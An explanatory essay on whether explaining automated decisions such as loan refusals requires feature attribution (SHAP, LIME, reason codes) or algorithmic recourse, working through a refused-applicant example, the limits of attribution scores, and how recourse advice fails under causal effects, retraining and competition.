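# Whether feature attribution and algorithmic recourse are needed for explaining AI decisions

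## What it means to explain an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely shapes, using data about that person. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to screen job applications, and judges in some countries consult them when deciding whether to grant bail. Explaining such a decision means, roughly, telling somebody why it came out as it did. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that works on this. Two of its methods dominate the explanation of decisions about individuals. Feature attribution assigns each piece of information about the person a number for its share in the result. Algorithmic recourse identifies changes the person could make to get a different result.

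Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must include feature attribution or algorithmic recourse, and part of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, observed broad agreement that AI systems should explain their behaviour but little agreement on what an explanation is. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, collected some of the competing definitions. Some scholars define an explanation as an answer to a "why" or "how" question, others as a hypothesis that links a cause to an effect. Martens and colleagues propose that a good explanation fits the recipient's mental model, meaning their working picture of the system. On that view, the same statement can be a good explanation for a bank's data scientist and a poor one for the bank's customer.

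### From features to a decision

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it works from features, which are pieces of information about each applicant, such as income or existing debts. A model is the rule or formula that turns these features into an output. The output is often a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender grants the loan if the score is above a chosen threshold.

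Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, write this step as a formula in which the decision is 1 (grant) if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. Here x̃ stands for the feature values in the lender's files, p̂ for the model's estimate of the probability of repayment, and τ for the threshold. The tilde is a reminder that the files may contain mistakes, and the hat that the estimate may be off. A lender can therefore apply its own threshold correctly and still refuse someone it would have accepted with correct data or a better model. Even a perfect estimate would leave some errors, because a borrower with excellent prospects can lose a job and default. To set τ, the lender has to choose which errors it will tolerate, and it cannot make that choice from the data alone.

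The model is usually only part of the system. As Martens and colleagues note, a system may combine several models and add business rules such as blacklists, any of which can decide a case. They also distinguish why the system denied credit from why the applicant is not creditworthy, two questions that a refused applicant is likely to confuse. A model can predict well from features that correlate with repayment but do not cause it. In that case, explaining the model shows why the system denied credit but not why the applicant is not creditworthy.

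### A refused applicant

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income or whose credit history is under 24 months. It refuses an applicant with debt payments at 45% of income and a credit history of 12 months. Either fact alone would have been enough for the refusal.

The first figure is the debt-to-income ratio. *What is a debt-to-income ratio?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines it as all of a person's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income before tax, and says that different lenders set different limits. Both grounds for refusal are ordinary. The sample refusal notice in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has checkboxes for "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Limited credit experience". It is also not unusual for two grounds to apply at once. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes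 a family that applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own, either of which bars admission under federal rules.

Four kinds of explanation would tell the applicant four different things:

- A feature attribution would give one number for how much the 45% debt ratio counted towards the refusal and another for how much the 12-month history counted.
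- A recourse recommendation would be to bring debt payments down to 40% of income or less and to apply again once the credit history has reached 24 months.
- A sufficient reason would be that debt payments take 45% of the applicant's income, which is enough for refusal whatever the credit history.
- A justification would set out why the lender is right to turn away people with such debts or so short a history, for instance because too many of them fail to repay.

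Feature attribution and algorithmic recourse each resemble other kinds of explanation. Reason codes, for example, are a short ranked list of the features that counted most against a person. The related term in US credit law is "principal reasons". The list doesn't assign numbers to the features, so it is not an attribution in the sense used here.

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to differ. The standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, is a person with an income of £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Recourse also requires that the person be able to make the change without too great a burden. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, defines the task as identifying which changes an individual can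 make to overturn an unfavourable decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of an applicant whom a lender would have accepted at the age of 50 or younger. This counterfactual is true but useless as advice, whereas the same applicant might be able to cancel some credit cards.

A sufficient reason, a notion from logic, is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. The applicant's refusal has two sufficient reasons, the high debt ratio and the short history, and neither has priority over the other. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls all the sufficient reasons joined by "or" the "complete reason". For this applicant, the complete reason is that the debt ratio is too high or the history is too short.

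### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The lender's rule is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read its rules or terms. It has two conditions, and anyone who sees them can work out the result for any applicant. Many models are instead black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two kinds: functions too complicated for any human to understand and functions their owners keep secret. The usual remedy is a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes afterwards. Such an explanation may be local, covering a single decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general.

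Rudin objects that these explanations cannot be fully faithful to how the system reached its decision. If a simpler model matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives it has no way to tell. Even when the two models give the same result, they may do so for different reasons. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record without using race. Because race is correlated with both, a simpler model could reproduce most of those predictions with a rule about race, and a defendant would then be given a reason that the original model did not use.

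That argument applies most strongly to explanations that imitate the model. A counterfactual can be tested on the model itself. To check the claim that a higher income would have secured the loan, one can enter the higher income and see whether the model approves the application. Wachter and colleagues consider it an advantage that a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts outside the system without conveying any of its internal logic. But a person may know what would have changed the result and still have little idea how the model arrived at it.

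If readable models were just as accurate, lenders would have less reason to accept any of these compromises. Rudin argues that with structured data and meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance. One example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, which does no better than three rules about age and past crimes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a case where a readable model did perform worse. Measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases, a black box scored 0.917, a readable model 0.900, and a predictor built solely from attributions of the black box 0.895. The paper takes this as support for keeping the black box and explaining it, since the explanations carried nearly as much information as the readable model. But these scores are averages over many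 cases, so a predictor can score well even when the explanation given to one refused applicant is false. The paper also acknowledges that a predictor built from unfaithful explanations could score well for the wrong reasons.

In lending, the choice is often less stark. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, report that the most common models for financial risk scoring are readable ones that add up a few points for each feature and that an analyst can convert into if-then rules. When a refusal follows from such a rule, that rule is a faithful explanation, though not necessarily a complete one. Where two rules apply, they would allow the lender to give only one, with a notice that there may be others. They also point out that lenders want to keep their models secret. A model can therefore be readable inside the bank but a black box, in Rudin's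 second sense, to the applicant.

### Who wants the explanation, and what for

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable, and sorts the people around a system by role. Three audiences matter most in lending. The decision subject is the person the lender is deciding about. The professional is the employee who works with the system's output and may be free to depart from it. The auditor, such as a staff member of a financial regulator or an ombudsman, examines the system from outside. Their interests can conflict. For example, an applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender may fear that an applicant who knows too much will game the system.

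*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that used explanation methods, found that engineers and data scientists, rather than the people affected by decisions, were the most common users of explanations. They mainly used them to check models before release. The study is seven years old, but its finding helps explain why many methods produce a list of numbers per feature, which suits someone looking for a fault in a model.

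Wachter and colleagues propose three aims for explanations given to the decision subject: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what could change the result in future. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the last two by time, since recourse aims at a future decision and contestation at a past one. Contestability is the ability of a decision subject to show that a decision is wrong and have it reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that recourse treats the refusal as correct and helps the person to change, whereas contestation starts from the possibility that the refusal is a mistake. Suppose the applicant's 45% includes a loan that the applicant has already paid off. Advice to reduce debts would then be irrelevant, and the applicant would need to see the figures on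 file.

Professionals and auditors also want to check the system. A loan officer wants to know whether to trust the output in a particular case, but a convincing explanation may encourage overreliance, the habit of following an AI's advice when it is wrong. An auditor usually asks about many cases together, such as whether the 24-month rule excludes some groups far more than others, and no explanation of a single refusal can answer that.

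Justification is relevant across these purposes, but authors use the word in different ways. For Huang and Grote, it concerns whether the use of the model as a whole is defensible. Developers and decision makers must show that it is, whereas in contestation the person refused must find the error. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) applies the word to single decisions as well: an explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. In both uses, an explanation can succeed where a justification fails. For example, the lender may report its rule accurately but have no good grounds for the 40% limit.

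### Three senses of "needed"

To ask whether attribution or recourse is "needed" is to ask one of three questions, and the answers may differ.

One question is whether anything can count as an explanation without feature attribution or recourse. A single counterexample would show that it can, and a lender's statement to a rejected applicant is a possible counterexample: "We refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and yours are at 45%." This answers a "why" question by reporting the rule that applied. It doesn't assign each feature a share of the decision or advise the applicant on how to change the outcome, and none of the definitions that Martens and colleagues collected requires either. Anyone who calls the statement incomplete has to say whether they mean that it isn't an explanation or only that it could be more useful.

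Usefulness is a separate matter, and depends on whether a given purpose requires feature attribution or recourse. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that, without an accepted definition of explainability, only a purpose ties an explanation method to the real world. The need for either method depends on that purpose and on what other information the person has. A loan applicant who intends to apply again must know what to change. They can work that out themselves if they have the lender's full rule, but with a black box they have no rule to consult and may depend entirely on a recourse recommendation.

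European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and US credit law requires the principal reasons for a refusal. The law can require such information even if it helps nobody, and an applicant may badly need advice that the lender has no legal duty to give. That need does not by itself mean that a refusal without advice is unexplained.

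## What feature attribution tells a person

A feature attribution is a function that takes a person's features and returns one number for each. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) uses this definition and adds that each number reflects the feature's relative contribution to the model's prediction for that person. Each attribution method has its own precise definition of "contribution".

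### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method. It rests on an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in the early 1950s for dividing a joint gain fairly among the players of a cooperative game. The players join one at a time, in every possible order, and a player's share is the average amount by which the gain rises when that player joins. In SHAP, the players are the features and the gain is the model's output. The formula for feature i is:

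φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The right-hand bracket is the change in the output when feature i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

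Shapley derived his formula from axioms. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares in two games played together are the sums of the shares in each. Lundberg and Lee use a related set of properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers, together with a baseline output, add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent gets 0.
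- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall.

Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) discusses an older method for decision trees whose numbers also add up, but that method violates consistency because it doesn't average over all orders.

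The proof determines the numbers only after someone has chosen v. Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so computing v(S) requires stand-in values for the features outside S. One option is to take them from a reference applicant. Suppose a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the reference applicant has neither a high debt ratio nor a short history. The calculation starts from the reference applicant, whose output is 0. Adding the 45% debt ratio first changes the output to 1, and the short history then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the history adds 1 and the debt ratio adds nothing. Each therefore gets an average of 0.5 over the two orders.

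Now suppose that the reference applicant has a long credit history but also exceeds the debt limit. The lender would refuse this person too, so the output starts at 1, neither fact can raise it, and both get 0. Both calculations are correct, because Shapley values divide the difference between the applicant's output and the reference's, and in this case the difference is 0. With many reference applicants, the method averages the results. If 60% of them had neither problem, each fact would get 0.3, because the other comparisons give 0.

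When features are correlated, one must also choose whether the stand-in values for credit history come from all applicants or only from those with debts similar to this applicant's. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using similar applicants, but some of their approximations assume that the features are independent, which is equivalent to using all applicants. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the features are independent. The difference can be large. If the stand-in values come only from similar applicants, postcode can get a non-zero score even if the model never uses it, because postcode is correlated with income.

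### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another method, LIME, which approximates the model near one case with a linear formula. LIME creates variants of the case by switching off some of its features, and runs the model on each variant. It then fits the linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original case. A variant at distance D from the case has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The linear formula's coefficients are the attribution.

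The refused applicant's two problems, a high debt ratio and a short history, can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. The lender approves only the case with neither problem. In a wide neighbourhood, all four cases count about equally. Removing the debt problem then changes the result only if the history is long, so the fitted coefficient for debt is about 0.5, as is the one for history. In a narrow neighbourhood, the fit depends almost entirely on the original case and the two variants that repair one problem. All three are refused, so both coefficients are close to 0.

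If D is the straight-line distance between the on/off patterns and each combination occurs once, the coefficient is q/(1 + q), where q = exp(−1/σ²). This gives 0.47 for σ = 3, 0.27 for σ = 1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.5. The low value is correct for cases close to the applicant's, since fixing one problem alone would not have secured the loan. But an applicant who saw it could easily conclude that debt had played no part.

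Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, so its results can violate local accuracy or consistency. They derive weights that make the same kind of regression produce Shapley values. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the choice of stand-in values remains.

### From scores to reason codes

Cheon and colleagues describe how lenders commonly turn attributions into reason codes. The lender computes SHAP or LIME scores for a refused applicant and names the highest-scoring features in a letter, usually without stating the comparison behind the scores.

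*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) sets out a version of this procedure developed at Wells Fargo. The bank selects a reference applicant whom it would approve, then divides the gap between that applicant's risk score and the refused applicant's among the features. Many references would meet this condition. Nair and colleagues report that a common practice is to choose one with values at or near the best possible, and suggest that median values may be more reasonable. Their method also works if the reference is the nearest point at which the refused applicant would be approved, or the nearest such point they could reach by changing only certain features.

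The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first, even for the same applicant and model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates a credit refusal for an applicant who recently fell seriously behind on a debt and is using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant is compared with a broad sample of people who only just passed, the late payments are the leading reason. When the comparison is with people who passed despite payment histories more like the applicant's, and who use 27% of their revolving credit on average, the leading reason is the applicant's use of revolving credit. Sudjianto and Burakov note that "neither choice follows from the Shapley allocation rule", and that the official interpretation of the US credit rules describes more than one comparison group.

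They also treat credit limit, balance and utilisation (the balance as a share of the limit) as a single block, because any two of them determine the third. This avoids comparisons with impossible records, such as a high balance on a low limit with low utilisation. However, when the block has a high score, somebody still has to decide separately whether the letter should mention a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation.

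### Scores and decisions

In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) write that counterfactuals explain a decision, whereas feature importance methods explain a predicted score, and that practitioners often overlook this difference. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 10%, and an applicant's risk is 40%, of which one feature accounts for 15 percentage points. Without those points the risk would be 25%, and the lender would still refuse. The feature has a large attribution but, on its own, no effect on the decision. The reverse happens in Greene and colleagues' hiring example, where adding Python to a CV would have secured an interview even though Python ranks below other features in the SHAP scores.

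A lender can avoid this mismatch by attributing the decision itself, as the calculations with 0 and 1 above do. But Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, raise a second objection, which still applies. If income and loan amount have the highest weights in a refusal, the applicant cannot tell whether changing one would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether changing both would still fail. They do not consider this a defect of the methods, which "were not designed to explain system decisions".

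In the example of the refused applicant, the attributions don't show whether the applicant has to repair one problem or both to get the loan. Under the lender's actual rule, the applicant has to repair both, and each problem gets 0.5. Suppose the lender instead refused only people who had both problems. Repairing either one would then be enough. But against a reference applicant with neither problem, whichever problem came first would add 0 and the other would add 1, so each would still get 0.5.

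Anyone who has the rule and a reference applicant can calculate the attribution numbers, but nobody can work back from those numbers to the rule. An applicant who knows the rule therefore loses little if the lender gives no attribution.

### Inferring the model's behaviour

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct, because "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. This would help a researcher or an auditor, but a refused applicant given a list of reason codes would still need to know how the assumptions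 affected that list.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some attribution methods, a user who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how a model behaves near a given person. For example, the user may be trying to tell whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The result holds if the model could be any of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks. It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning that features which do not interact get the scores they would get on their own. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slope along a path from a baseline to the case.

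The proof constructs two models, one whose output rises with the feature near the person and one whose output falls. It then changes each model away from the person until both produce the same attribution, which is possible because the attribution also depends on how the model treats the baseline cases, and these may be very different from the person. A positive score therefore does not guarantee that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of 0 does not guarantee that changing the feature will have no effect.

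To check whether this is only a worst case that real models avoid, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one feature at a time to see how the networks responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and methods based on the model's slope could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

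The theorem does not apply to every model. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods correctly identify linear models. Lenders can also restrict a model in advance. For example, Nair and colleagues used a neural network with a monotonicity constraint, which can ensure that the estimated risk never falls as debts rise. With this constraint, a positive score for debts above the reference level points in the right direction, but anyone who knows about the constraint already knows the direction.

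*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, but finds that scoring features in groups can succeed where scoring them singly fails. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that a user with a specific question about a model test it more directly, by changing the inputs, running the model many times and looking at the results. For such questions, this can outperform many attribution methods.

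### Irrelevant features with high scores

João Marques-Silva and his co-authors have argued since 2023 that SHAP's theory is itself flawed. Their overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), includes a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Whenever x₁ is 1, the output is 1. When x₁ is 0, the output is −0.5 if x₂ is 0 and 1.5 if x₂ is 1. The case to explain has both features at 1.

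The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. Learning first that x₁ is 1 raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25, and learning x₂ then changes nothing. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output to 1.25, and learning x₁ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The effects of x₁ cancel out, so its Shapley value is 0, while x₂ gets 0.25. Yet when x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in classification models and in models with smooth, continuous outputs.

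They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and they call scores misleading if a relevant feature gets 0 or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. SHAP clearly fails by that standard, but its defenders can question the standard. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argued that there can be more than one true feature-based explanation. They imagine a model that rates a film review 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review with both words, "nice" alone is sufficient for the 0.7. But the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because the model would use "good" if "nice" were missing.

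Both accounts are accurate. A sufficient reason concerns this review as it stands, while a Shapley value averages over versions of it with words removed. This defence of Shapley values suits a developer who wants to know what the model responds to in general, but it is weaker for a refused applicant, who asks about one decision and would naturally take a high score to mean that the feature affected it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also lists misleading importance scores as a known limitation of Shapley-based methods.

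Létoffé and colleagues would keep Shapley's formula but set v(S) to 1 if holding the features in S fixed guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In their example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The loan applicant's two facts get 0.5 each, with no need for a reference applicant. But they would also get 0.5 each if the lender refused only people with both problems, so the applicant can't tell even from the corrected scores whether resolving one problem would be enough.

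The new scores are also hard to compute. The paper's tool, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling, and for complex models it checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases. The paper compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, the average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers. The paper concludes that there is essentially no correlation, although the overlap was substantial on a few small datasets. Since the tools calculate different quantities, low overlap alone does not show which ranking is better.

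### Debugging and auditing

Attribution is most reliable when the score is a plain sum. Nair and colleagues show that in a linear model without interactions, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. The order of the features no longer matters, and the contributions come directly from the model's own arithmetic. Points-based credit scorecards work this way. The lender still has to choose a reference but can state that choice in a sentence.

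Attributions can help developers find faults in complex models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data that its accuracy did not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A list of influential features would quickly reveal this error.

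An auditor could look in the same way for signs that a lending model relies on a feature it should ignore. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, however, SHAP did little better than guessing at identifying such features. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but a low score does not show that the model ignores the feature. To check, the auditor can change only that feature and run the model again. Developers can do the same, but a refused applicant normally has no access to the model and cannot check whether the reasons in the letter are correct.

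## What algorithmic recourse tells a person

Algorithmic recourse shows the refused applicant whether to fix the debt ratio, the credit history or both, something the feature attributions did not show. Most methods for finding the necessary changes build on counterfactual explanations.

### The nearest counterfactual

Many different sets of inputs would have led to an approval. Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the person's actual inputs. In simplified form, the problem is:

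minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the person's features, x′ the altered features, f the model, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. In practice, the method minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where the first term penalises any gap between the model's output and the desired one. It raises the weight λ until the gap is small enough.

Features come in different units, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people, and add up the results. Suppose this deviation is 10 percentage points for debt ratios and 24 months for credit histories. Cutting the applicant's debt ratio by 5 points then counts as 0.5, and so does lengthening the credit history by 12 months. This distance tends to produce counterfactuals that change only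 a few features, which makes them easier to read.

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The search returned fractional values for race, such as 0.3, although the data contained only 0 and 1. After they ruled those out, one student's counterfactual changed the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and the student's race to white. An auditor would want to know that the prediction depended on race, but the student could not change their race to get a better prediction.

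### Constraints on the search

Recourse methods therefore limit which changes count. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the standard version, which goes back to *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), as follows:

minimise cost(δ; x) subject to h(x + δ) ≠ h(x), δ ∈ F and x + δ ∈ P

In this formula, δ is the change to the person's features and h is the decision. The cost represents the person's effort and replaces the distance. F is the set of changes that are feasible for the person. It excludes changing one's race, for example, and allows age only to increase. Some limits depend on other features, such as when people on temporary visas cannot apply for credit.

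P is the set of plausible profiles, which excludes combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a 20-year-old with a 15-year credit history. A profile can be plausible without being directly attainable. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a credit score. Similar people with higher scores may well exist, but nobody can set their own score directly, because it changes only when something else does, such as salary or savings.

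With enough constraints, a person may have no recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* proves that a linear model gives everyone recourse if it uses at least one feature that people can raise or lower without limit, but that a feature nobody can change may leave some people without recourse.

### Actions with side effects

The standard version of recourse assumes a person can change each feature on its own. Karimi and colleagues show how this fails when one feature influences another. In their example, a lender approves applicants if their salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactual keeps the salary the same and raises the balance to $30,000.

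Suppose that people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would then add $3,000 to the balance, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 is exactly $225,000. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the feature's range, and by that measure the raise takes about half as much effort as saving an extra $5,000. A search for the nearest counterfactual misses the raise because a salary of $85,000 would not be enough without the added savings.

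Advice can also fail if it ignores the side effects of a change. A farming team might learn that its rice would yield more at a higher altitude, all else being equal. But if each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, moving the paddy uphill may not improve the yield.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of altered profiles. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that states how each feature depends on others. For each action, they keep the person's individual circumstances fixed, set the chosen feature to its new value and recalculate every feature that depends on it. They then pick the action that requires the least effort among those that lead to approval.

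On a German credit dataset, the standard method's advice to a 32-year-old man was to wait six years, while the causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 people who were refused credit, the standard advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the chosen measure of effort and on causal equations that the researchers estimated from the data.

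Wachter and colleagues left causal models out because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also wanted people to use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, which does not require a causal model, since correcting a wrong income figure does not change a person's savings. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction. Explaining which profile would have succeeded requires knowing only the model, while recommending actions also requires knowing how features affect one another in the world. A lender that knows its own model perfectly can therefore give a true counterfactual explanation but still give bad advice.

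### The refused applicant's options

The refused applicant has to bring debt payments down from 45% to 40% of income and wait 12 months before reapplying. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month before tax and pays $1,800 towards debts could reach 40% by cutting the payments by $200 or raising income to $4,500.

If the lender has found the easiest change that would get the loan approved, and that change includes fixing two problems, the applicant can infer that fixing either one alone would not have been enough. If the lender refused only people with both problems, its advice would name just the easier fix, and the applicant might never learn of the other. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, argue that a system should offer several realistic alternatives, since different people can act on different ones.

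Side effects matter for this applicant too. If $200 of the monthly payments goes towards a loan with ten instalments left, waiting 12 months will fix both problems. But if the lender measures credit history from the oldest open account, paying off and closing that account could lengthen the wait. If the next-oldest account is four months old, the wait becomes 20 months.

This lender would still reject an applicant who followed only half the advice. A longer history cannot make up for high debts here, whereas in the example from Karimi and colleagues a higher salary can make up for low savings. Someone who can neither cut their payments nor earn more has no recourse, and someone who needs the money this year has none in time, even though the counterfactual is true for both of them.

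### When the model or the threshold moves

Recourse methods usually assume that the model will be the same when the person reapplies, but lenders and employers retrain their models. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the advice leads to the change. In their example, a company screens applicants for a software engineering job with a model that favours people who have a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A rejected applicant could take a degree, which teaches relevant skills, or use a tool that posts automatic updates to GitHub every day. If many choose the tool, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may give it no weight. Applicants who followed that advice may then be rejected again.

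König and colleagues compare three methods: counterfactual explanations, causal recourse, and a version of causal recourse that requires the person to become qualified, not just to be predicted qualified. They prove that advice can become invalid if it targets features that are effects of being qualified, or if such features influence which action the method recommends. In their experiments, the first two methods often gave advice that failed after the model was retrained, while the third remained valid in a wide range of settings. In lending, paying off a debt makes a new loan easier to repay, but moving the debt into a partner's name might lower the recorded debt ratio just as much without making repayment easier. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) warns that advice to make changes like the transfer makes models less accurate, so their owners keep redesigning them and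 what a person must do to get a favorable decision keeps changing.

Advice can also fail when the model stays the same but places are limited. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) describes four candidates for two places. The two rejected candidates learn that they need a score of 0.51, and both reach it. When they reapply, a new candidate with a higher score takes one place, so one of them is rejected again. In simulations with repeated rounds of applications, only about 40% of those who carried out standard advice and reapplied were successful. Setting higher targets could raise that share to about 95%, but fewer people reached them. The longer the advice had to remain valid, the fewer people carried it out.

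The problem is worse if the people accepted the first time also compete again, as in the model in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026). The model's formulas imply that if everyone who takes the advice lands exactly on the old threshold, the original winners still fill all the places and nobody benefits. Jabbari finds that anticipating the new threshold makes advice considerably more reliable. Setting a separate target for each person can achieve the highest success rates, but it requires more effort from applicants.

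Neither study shows that recourse fails wherever many people use it. A lender with fixed requirements and enough money can approve everyone who meets them. But when the number of places is fixed, better advice can change who succeeds but not how many. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models a contest in which every rejected candidate tries to improve. In this model, the candidates selected at the start determine both the standard others must meet and the direction in which they must improve, which widens the initial gaps.

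Having several lenders helps only if applicants spread out among them. If lender A is the easiest for two applicants to qualify with but has one loan left, advice that is best for each of them separately will send both to A. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) proposes matching applicants to lenders to maximize the total benefit. This requires a central planner who knows how hard it would be for each applicant to qualify with each lender and how many loans each lender can make.

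### When costs differ between people

The distance calculation above gave a 12-month wait the same weight as a five-point cut in the debt ratio. The wait may be far worse for someone whose car has just broken down. Beretta argues that no single cost function suits everyone, and describes an interactive tool in which people change the features themselves and judge which changes are realistic.

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, instead ask people in advance which features they cannot change and how hard the others would be to change. They tested this on partly synthetic loan data with four features that people can in principle change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. When all four could be changed, an exact search found plausible recourse for 96% of refused people. The share fell to 80% with three features, 54% with two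 and 22% with one. With only one feature, a faster, approximate method found a way to approval for 84% of people, but only 26% of its recommendations passed the plausibility test. When people only ranked the features by difficulty, without ruling any out, the exact search still succeeded for 96%.

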